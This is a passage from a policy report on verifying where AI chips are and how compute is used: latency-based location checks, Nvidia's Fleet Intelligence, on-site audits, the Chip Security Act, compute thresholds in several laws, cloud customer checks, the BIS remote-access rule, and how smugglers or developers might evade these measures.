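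A more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The same reply then puts the chip within 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. A reply of 20 milliseconds puts the chip within 2,000 km at the fibre speed but within 3,000 km at the vacuum speed, so only the fibre figure excludes Shenzhen. The vacuum figure is safer because no equipment can beat that speed. An evader with a radio or satellite link could beat the fibre speed, because radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

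The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Congested networks, roundabout cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all make it look farther away than it is. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. A slow reply proves little, since it could come from a chip in Malaysia with a poor connection or from a chip in China. The operator of the landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply.

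Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, so using several narrows its location to the area where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a GPU in a cloud data centre, using the speed-of-light limit. The measurements were consistent with the true site and ruled out 9 of 11 false sites around the world, but not the other two. One of the 169 measuring points that responded recorded an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong. The experimenters discarded it by looking for the location that agreed with the most measurements. A real system would need a similar check, because the method depends on accurate landmark locations.

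Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such tracking would give a general, country-level location. That is usually enough to check an export licence, but the country is harder to establish near a border. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 150 km from China. A landmark there could rule out China only if the chip's reply arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or 1 millisecond, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip would use part of that time to sign the reply.

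GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. O'Gara and colleagues note that other satellite services, such as the authenticated signal of Europe's Galileo system, may offer better protection against false signals. Any satellite service would still require an extra receiver, whereas the timing method uses a network connection and a signing key that recent AI chips already have.

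### Prototypes and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Engineers have tried the timing method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer describes a successful demonstration that used rented Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verification network would not need its own buildings. Avellar and Grunewald also call the H100 prototype successful, but "rudimentary". Neither account names the people who ran the trial or gives a measured accuracy. The trial is good evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but it does not show how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms.

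Nvidia has since built its own version. In late 2025 it privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones. Nvidia (2026) launched the resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 as a tool for monitoring and optimising large numbers of GPUs.

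TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data about the chips, without changing anything, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It supports the Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It also checks cryptographically that components are genuine, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so its evidence is weaker for the H200s that BIS has approved for China.

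The software was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since any operator could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud firms in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which gives firms a reason to enrol.

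On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to run the software. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

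Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small number compared with the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China. Nvidia has not announced a timetable, penalties for refusal, or the exact method of checking locations during audits. The requirement also does not cover the buyers who matter most for smuggling, because a shell company that orders servers to resell them is not a neocloud and has no reason to install the program.

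Relying on the seller to check its own customers poses a further difficulty. Shortly before BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his dealings with the firm "completely normal" and said Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs. The count may have been accurate, but outsiders had no way to confirm it, so a regulator would want to see the signed replies itself.

### How an evader could fake a location

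To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, an evader has to produce a fast reply. Adding delay is easy, but it makes the chip look farther from the landmark. That helps the evader only if officials treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an evader could also speed up replies by using dark fibre, private cable that carries no other traffic. The chip would then answer faster than a chip in its position normally could, which would fool a system based on typical internet delays but not one based on the vacuum limit. The stricter test requires landmarks close to the chips, because otherwise honest owners will fail it too. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. The landmarks need protection, because an attacker who controls one can invent the times.

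Stealing the signing key from the chip is more serious, because a small computer in Malaysia holding the key could answer immediately on behalf of a chip in China. Without the key, that computer would have to forward the random number to China and wait for the answer, causing a detectable delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would make a location check much more trustworthy than one based on today's chips.

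Each chip has its own key, however, so the thief has to repeat the work for every chip. The main defence of software checks in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* is that, although they are weaker than tamper-proof hardware, a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument about bulk smuggling, but it is less reassuring about a laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips.

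### On-site audits

An audit checks whether the chips are physically at the site. The owner sends the auditor the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the delivery records. At the site, the auditor looks for a random sample of the chips, compares their serial numbers with the records, photographs the equipment and reports any discrepancy. BIS could conduct the audits itself or accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

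The records are a weak point because BIS knows from licences and export filings how many chips a company has received over time, but not what it holds today. It requires inventory logs and reports every six months from approved foreign data centres known as Data Center Validated End Users, but its general record-keeping rules do not require such logs from other owners.

With a good inventory, an auditor does not need to check many chips. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 5% of them, or 500, are missing. If the auditor picks 60 chips at random from the inventory, the chance that all of them are present is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

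The size of the data centre hardly affects this result. If 5% of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would work just as well. The share of chips missing matters much more. If only 1% were missing, 60 checks would reveal a gap 45% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. A small theft from a large data centre is therefore easy to overlook. An auditor who finds one gap still knows little about how many other chips are missing, so the finding should lead to a full count.

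The auditor has to choose which serial numbers to check from the register, before seeing the racks. A sample of 60 chips picked from the racks would include only chips that are still there, so it could not show whether any are missing.

The calculation also assumes that each chip inspectors see is the one they came to check. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had set out dummy servers for inspectors after shipping the real ones to China. The dummies did not work, but they carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. According to the indictment, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the staff they meet, check the labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment runs. A better test is to switch on the selected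 chip and have it sign a random number, which a dummy cannot do.

Advance notice also undermines the sampling. The 500 missing chips would fill about 63 ordinary eight-chip servers, and an owner with a week's warning could borrow that many from another site. Rehman (2026) makes this objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, because the bill calls for "periodic" audits, a word that does not require visits to be random or at short notice. Even surprise visits can fail if an owner has two data centres and auditors visit them a month apart, because the owner could move the same chips from one to the other between visits. Auditors can prevent this by checking both sites on the same day.

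### Recalls and video inspections

Some checks don't require inspectors to travel. In a random return request, BIS would choose particular serial numbers and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. The short deadline would make it difficult, though not impossible, to fly a chip in from another country. BIS could reduce that risk by requiring owners to use a courier that records where it collects the parcel.

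Avellar and Grunewald argue that removing chips would not disrupt data centres much, because technicians already replace faulty ones. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. Recalling 60 chips, enough for the 95% assurance in the audit example, would more than double the number removed that year, so the burden is small only if BIS recalls a few chips from each of many owners. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. A trial could start in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

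Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code. Cameras that sign their footage would also help, especially if each camera were in view of another.

All these methods check only places that someone has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting declared nuclear facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. A smuggled chip is likely to be in a building that no licence names. An audit can establish that the chip is missing, but investigators have to find it.

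Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found timing checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended combining them with a small number of inspections. Timing checks can run all year and direct inspectors to owners whose chips have stopped responding, while inspectors can catch a stolen key or a dummy server.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

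The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into a legal duty. In June 2026 its House sponsor, Huizenga, offered a version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). This version would cover controlled AI chips, and products containing them, that are designed or marketed for data centres. Any such product exported or transferred abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether it had been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or another country chosen by the Commerce Secretary.

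The Act would not prescribe a single mechanism. It lists several that would qualify:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that all its chips are accounted for, if the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- timing checks with a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
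- any other method that the Secretary considers capable of showing "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could vary the required mechanisms by region or company. A US cloud provider running its own data centre in Germany might only have to make regular statements, while a reseller in Malaysia might have to accept timing checks.

| Time after the Act becomes law | Commerce Secretary's task |
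|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| Within 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms to propose |
| Within 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| Within 1 year | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms |
| Within 2 years, then annually for 3 years | Report on possible improvements |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require improved mechanisms, if appropriate |

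If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and the improved ones might not be required until about the end of 2030. These are deadlines, so the Secretary could act sooner.

The Act would also let the Secretary verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a register of chips' locations and current users. Designers, sellers and shippers would have to supply this information on request. The register would be optional, which Rehman considers a mistake because its records could later help verify an international treaty. A register would also help with audits, because auditors need a list of chips to sample from. Breaching the Act would carry the same penalties as other export control violations.

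The text would not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, which disable a chip, geofencing, which restricts where a chip will run, or physical changes to chips. But it would not forbid the Secretary to use other legal powers to impose these measures. It would not apply to chips in the United States or to contract manufacturers such as TSMC. The Secretary could waive requirements that placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, but only after meeting several conditions, including sending Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand.

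Exporters might gain something in return, because the first report to Congress could recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. A government that can see where chips are has less reason to refuse a licence to a buyer in a risky location.

### How the bill became weaker

Early versions of the bill left more room for interpretation but set shorter deadlines. The version published by the House Select Committee on China defined a chip security mechanism only as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. According to Rehman, the May 2025 bill would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days. An August 2025 amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), allowed a year but explicitly required a mechanism "that permits location verification".

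The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. Huizenga said in a committee statement that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry. The revised bill kept the one-year deadline, accepted audits as an alternative to timing checks, and required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". It also told the Secretary to make companies report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted.

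Huizenga's June text for the defence bill relaxed both requirements. The mechanisms would only have to be consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, and the final rule "may include" a reporting duty. The second change could matter a great deal, because a smuggled chip will usually stop responding to checks, and if the company that notices does not have to tell BIS, the government may never find out.

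The eventual law may differ from the June text. When negotiators cleared the Act for the final defence package in December, people familiar with the talks told Eastland that it had changed minimally. She describes the Act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of mechanisms in the June text.

### Security and foreign trust

Nvidia's best-known objection is that tracking could create new security holes. In August 2025 it said that "backdoors and kill switches" would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Taipei Times, 2025). China's cyber regulator had already questioned the company about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking was not yet viable and could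 do more harm than good.

In a timing check, the chip signs a number and the server measures how long this takes, without seeing the customer's data. This requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Fleet Intelligence, whose code customers can inspect, can read information about a chip but cannot disable it. The security objection is therefore much stronger against off-switches than against location checks. Location checks still carry some risk, because any program that runs on servers holding valuable models could contain a flaw, and Fleet Intelligence collects far more than the chip's location.

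A location check can also be designed to reveal less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that measures its distance from a landmark without identifying itself, then reports only that it is in a permitted area. This would suit customers who do not want a US company to know exactly where they operate, but officials would have to trust the chip's measurement.

Foreign buyers may object to American tracking however secure it is. CSIS warns that poorly designed measures could erode the trust that supports US dominance of the chip industry. The shortage of Chinese alternatives limits this risk for now, and the Act includes a waiver in case competition grows stronger later.

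### Feasibility and cost

The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private that of course they could meet the technical requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account and reports him as saying that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment.

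Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but there is now other evidence that location verification is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since developed it and is requiring some customers to use it.

Trade associations have a stronger argument when they ask for tests "at a global deployment scale". A method that works on a few H100s may still produce too many false alarms across a million chips. If 0.5% of them failed to respond in a given month for innocent reasons, someone would have to investigate 5,000 cases. The Action Fund replies that the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence they demand. A phased introduction, starting in countries with a high risk of diversion,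 would address both sides' concerns, and the June text would allow it.

Critics have also argued that the timetable is too short because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. But timing checks on recent Nvidia chips need no such change. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that the necessary key is already inside them. IAPS estimates that a firmware update could take as little as six months.

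The technology is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. Even the higher figure is only about $14 a year for each chip that BIS approved for China in six months. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the committee version of the bill, estimates that the government would spend $12 million by 2031. These sums would pay for rules and equipment. Following up thousands of suspicious results could cost much more, and BIS is already short of investigators.

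### Silent and stored chips

Timing checks cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, when many of them disappear, because a boxed chip cannot respond to a landmark server. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers typically import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and send them on to China. The new owner can then keep the chips disconnected from any landmark.

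The remedy is to treat a missed check as a warning. BIS could register every exported chip and require its owner to connect it at the approved site by a set date, then at regular intervals. A diverted chip would miss its first deadline. The owner of a broken or stored chip would have to explain why it had not connected, and an auditor could ask to see it. The purpose of the timing check would then be to let honest owners clear their chips easily, so that investigators can concentrate on the rest.

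It works only if BIS learns of failures and a missed deadline has consequences. A shell company may have closed before anyone asks questions, and the useful response then is to refuse further sales to the people behind it and warn their suppliers. The Act would also not cover chips already abroad until they changed hands, because it would apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip after the rule takes effect.

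A chip that answers every check on time may still be serving a forbidden customer over the internet. To detect that, a regulator needs to know who is using the chip and what they are running on it, which the chip's location cannot show.

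## Reporting compute and checking cloud customers

A government can learn something about how chips are used by requiring developers to report how much compute they put into a model, and cloud providers to find out who is renting their chips. Neither requirement needs new hardware, and several governments already impose one or the other.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training compute in FLOP is roughly:

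training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

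Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve on useful work. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so together they perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. The training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on the third day, and 10²⁶, the threshold in several other laws, after about 29 days. By the first formula, 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

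A regulator with both sets of figures can check one against the other. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, to allow this check. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.8 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the first estimate.

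The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend requiring both, because a large gap between the two results would be a reason to investigate. Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That margin is realistic, but it leaves room for developers to choose assumptions that lower their estimates. For example, a developer that claims 30% utilisation when the true figure is 40% lowers its estimate by 25%, which is within the margin.

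The number format also matters because these laws, unlike the TPP score in export rules, count operations without regard to bit length. At the same utilisation, the hypothetical run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

Developers also have to decide which computing to count. In the EU they must count the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). Erben and colleagues would count all computing that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. They expect disputes to continue, because any definition gives developers a reason to choose training methods that fall outside it.

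### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. The European Union, California and South Korea have thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
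| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
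| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus tests of the model's technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; manage incidents; report the results | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

The EU also has a lower threshold, presuming that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, images or video. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP but raised the number after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

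The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer must then notify the AI Office within two weeks. This period starts as soon as the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give a first notice once they have decided how much compute to use, typically three or four weeks before training, and submit fuller reports after training and when the model is final. Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but they will not yet have a model to test.

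California's law has no comparable requirement to report the compute figure. Developers work out for themselves whether the law covers them, and the state learns this mainly from the documents they publish.

The penalties differ enormously. The hypothetical 29-day run would use about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. California's fine for one violation would add less than 1% to that cost, and Korea's fine is trivial for any company that can afford such a run. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

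The 10²⁶ threshold came into use through US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked. The order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, if its chips were in one data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. Measured by 16-bit peak speed, that threshold equals about 101,000 H100s, almost exactly the size of the cluster in the example. Neither the California law nor the New York law replaced the cluster reporting requirement.

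### How know-your-customer checks work in the cloud

Banks check who their customers are to prevent money laundering, and Erben and colleagues propose similar know-your-customer checks for cloud companies. A provider would:

1. verify the customer's identity from official documents;
2. trace its owners up to the ultimate parent company or person;
3. add up the chips that the customer rents through all its accounts;
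4. report or refuse the customer if the total passes a set limit or the ownership is suspicious.

The provider can carry out the third step using its billing records, without looking at the customer's data. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could perform at most 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, or about 4 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. The provider can then warn the regulator that the customer may be training a model above the EU threshold. It can't tell from the billing records whether the customer was training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering questions from the public.

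The United States proposed a general duty of this kind in January 2024, when BIS drafted a rule requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the rule when the executive order behind the reporting requirement was revoked a year later. In Europe, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand such checks or obtain cloud providers' records. Providers may also resist because they have promised their customers confidentiality.

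A regulator learns little from these checks about the largest developers, whose cloud providers are already well known. The checks are more useful for finding an unknown customer that suddenly rents 20,000 chips. Such a customer can hide behind a reseller, which rents chips in bulk and then rents them to others. The cloud provider then knows only the reseller, unless it has to ask who the reseller's customers are.

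### The US rule on remote access

BIS adopted that kind of duty on 16 November 2026 solely to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they may not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this rental trade grew. An October 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule was not explicit about whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

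The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. As with direct sales, whether a company is covered depends on its ownership as well as its location. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for such a company or provides it with models, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

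A large amount means more than 12 million TPP in total across the chips these companies can access. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so 758 of them, or about 95 ordinary servers, would exceed the limit. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 newer chips each, would also exceed it. BIS refers to providing this much to "companies" in one passage and to "an entity" in another, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together.

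The rule makes suppliers responsible for knowing who their customers' customers are. A company selling servers to a data centre in Thailand has to obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption deals with the problem of proving knowledge, which makes other export cases difficult.

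The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

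The limit is very low compared with the thresholds in safety laws. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. But a developer can still do useful work within the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100 but slower links between chips. The same run would take about five months on 757 H800s, so the rule would slow a company that wanted to repeat V3 on rented chips but not stop it.

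### Gaps in the remote-access rule

The rule leaves a gap inside the United States. It controls exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre on US soil, as National Law Review points out. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

Another gap is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. However, the same chips could train a language model, and a customer could change its work after describing it. Katten also found that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by saying that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90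 days but then need a licence.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS can legally impose every part of the rule without it.

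BIS also says that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the total computing power of a data centre's chips. Data centres that relied on the earlier advice may therefore have broken the law for three years, and BIS encourages them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable". A court may have to decide, and until then the threat of penalties gives cloud companies a reason to turn away Chinese customers, even those below the limit.

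The rule will give thousands of suppliers and data centres practice in tracing who owns their customers and adding up those customers' compute. It doesn't require anyone to ask whether a customer is developing a dangerous model safely, but a safety regulator could ask for the same ownership and compute records.

### Registers of chips and clusters

Customer checks leave the information scattered among companies. A register would bring it together, so officials could see when one owner controls chips in several places. Proposals differ over whether to list individual chips or whole clusters. No law yet specifies everything an entry of either kind must contain, but existing duties and proposals suggest what it would need to include.

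| | Chip register | Cluster register |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Serial number, product name and TPP | Number and type of chips, total computing power and network speed |
| Place | Approved site and date of the last location check | Address, power capacity and links to other data centres |
| People | Seller, current owner and their ultimate parents | Owner, operator and largest customers |
| Changes | Every resale, move, loss or disposal | Expansion, sale and changes of main customer |

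The November rule requires suppliers to file monthly reports on licence-free shipments to US-owned companies in the five newly controlled countries, which creates a small part of a chip register. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Serial numbers are not on the list, so an auditor could not use the reports alone to choose particular chips to inspect.

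Other countries could collect similar information themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, and attributes the plan to the country's trade minister. The two figures are useful together because a data centre that draws far more power than its declared chips could need may be hiding others.

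A cluster register kept for safety purposes could leave out most data centres. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within 180 days takes about 16,000 H100s, and a company with 5,000 would need more than a year and a half. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large clusters and treat their owners as candidates for closer checks. But a register shows only a cluster's capacity, not what its owner uses it for. In one year, the 100,000-chip cluster could complete twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or only serve finished models.

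A central list of the world's most valuable computers, with their addresses and tenants, would also attract spies and saboteurs. Officials could reduce the danger by restricting access to individual entries and publishing only totals.

### False reports and split workloads

All of these systems rely on figures from the companies they regulate. A developer can understate its utilisation, leave out an early stage of training or fail to report a model at all. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand documents and evaluate models, and it sent its first formal requests to developers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and summaries of training data. So there is little public evidence yet of how well the AI Office can check compute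 figures.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a model's test results with its reported compute. If the model performs much better than others trained with the same amount, officials should ask why. The gap wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because a better algorithm could also explain it. Protected channels for whistleblowers would help, since dozens of employees may know how long a large run lasted and how many chips it used. The alternative is to measure the compute independently of the developer's account.

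A developer can also hide a large run from cloud providers by dividing it among them. Suppose it rents 25,000 H100s from each of four companies for 29 days. Each provider would calculate that its chips could have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, which is below 10²⁶, even though the whole run reached 10²⁶. Training one model across four sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data over relatively slow connections.

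A developer can more easily use the providers in turn, saving the model at the end of each week and continuing with the next company. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy that in under four hours, so switching providers slows the run by almost nothing.

A developer that splits a training run still has its duties under the EU and California thresholds, since both count all the compute that goes into a model, but a breach becomes harder to detect. The remedy is for providers to report customers' compute use to a single authority, even when it is well below the legal threshold, so that the authority can add the figures together. This works only if the authority can tell when customers with different names have the same owner.

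The November rule is more vulnerable because splitting may be legal under it. BIS adds up computing power within one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, keeping each company below the limit. If the developer then trained one model across all ten, BIS might argue that it had linked their data centres. But the rule depends on what the supplier or operator knows, and the companies might not know about one another.

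### Compute spent after training

Thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities come from the compute used to train it, most of it in one long initial run. Erben and colleagues think the link between training compute and abilities has weakened. By one estimate they cite, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training that improved its reasoning. The EU and California count such training, but a developer that updates a model every few weeks may find it hard to say when the total crossed the threshold or whether the result is a new model.

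Neither counts the compute used to run the finished model for customers. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a short answer of 500 tokens from a model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 10¹⁵ operations. A reasoning model may first write 50,000 tokens of intermediate steps, which takes a hundred times as much compute. This lets it solve harder problems without adding to its training compute, so a developer can make a system more capable in use without moving closer to a threshold.

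Another way to save compute is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under EU rules on synthetic data, some of the compute used to produce those answers can count toward the total. But if the answers came from another company's model, the developer may not know how much compute that was.

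### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

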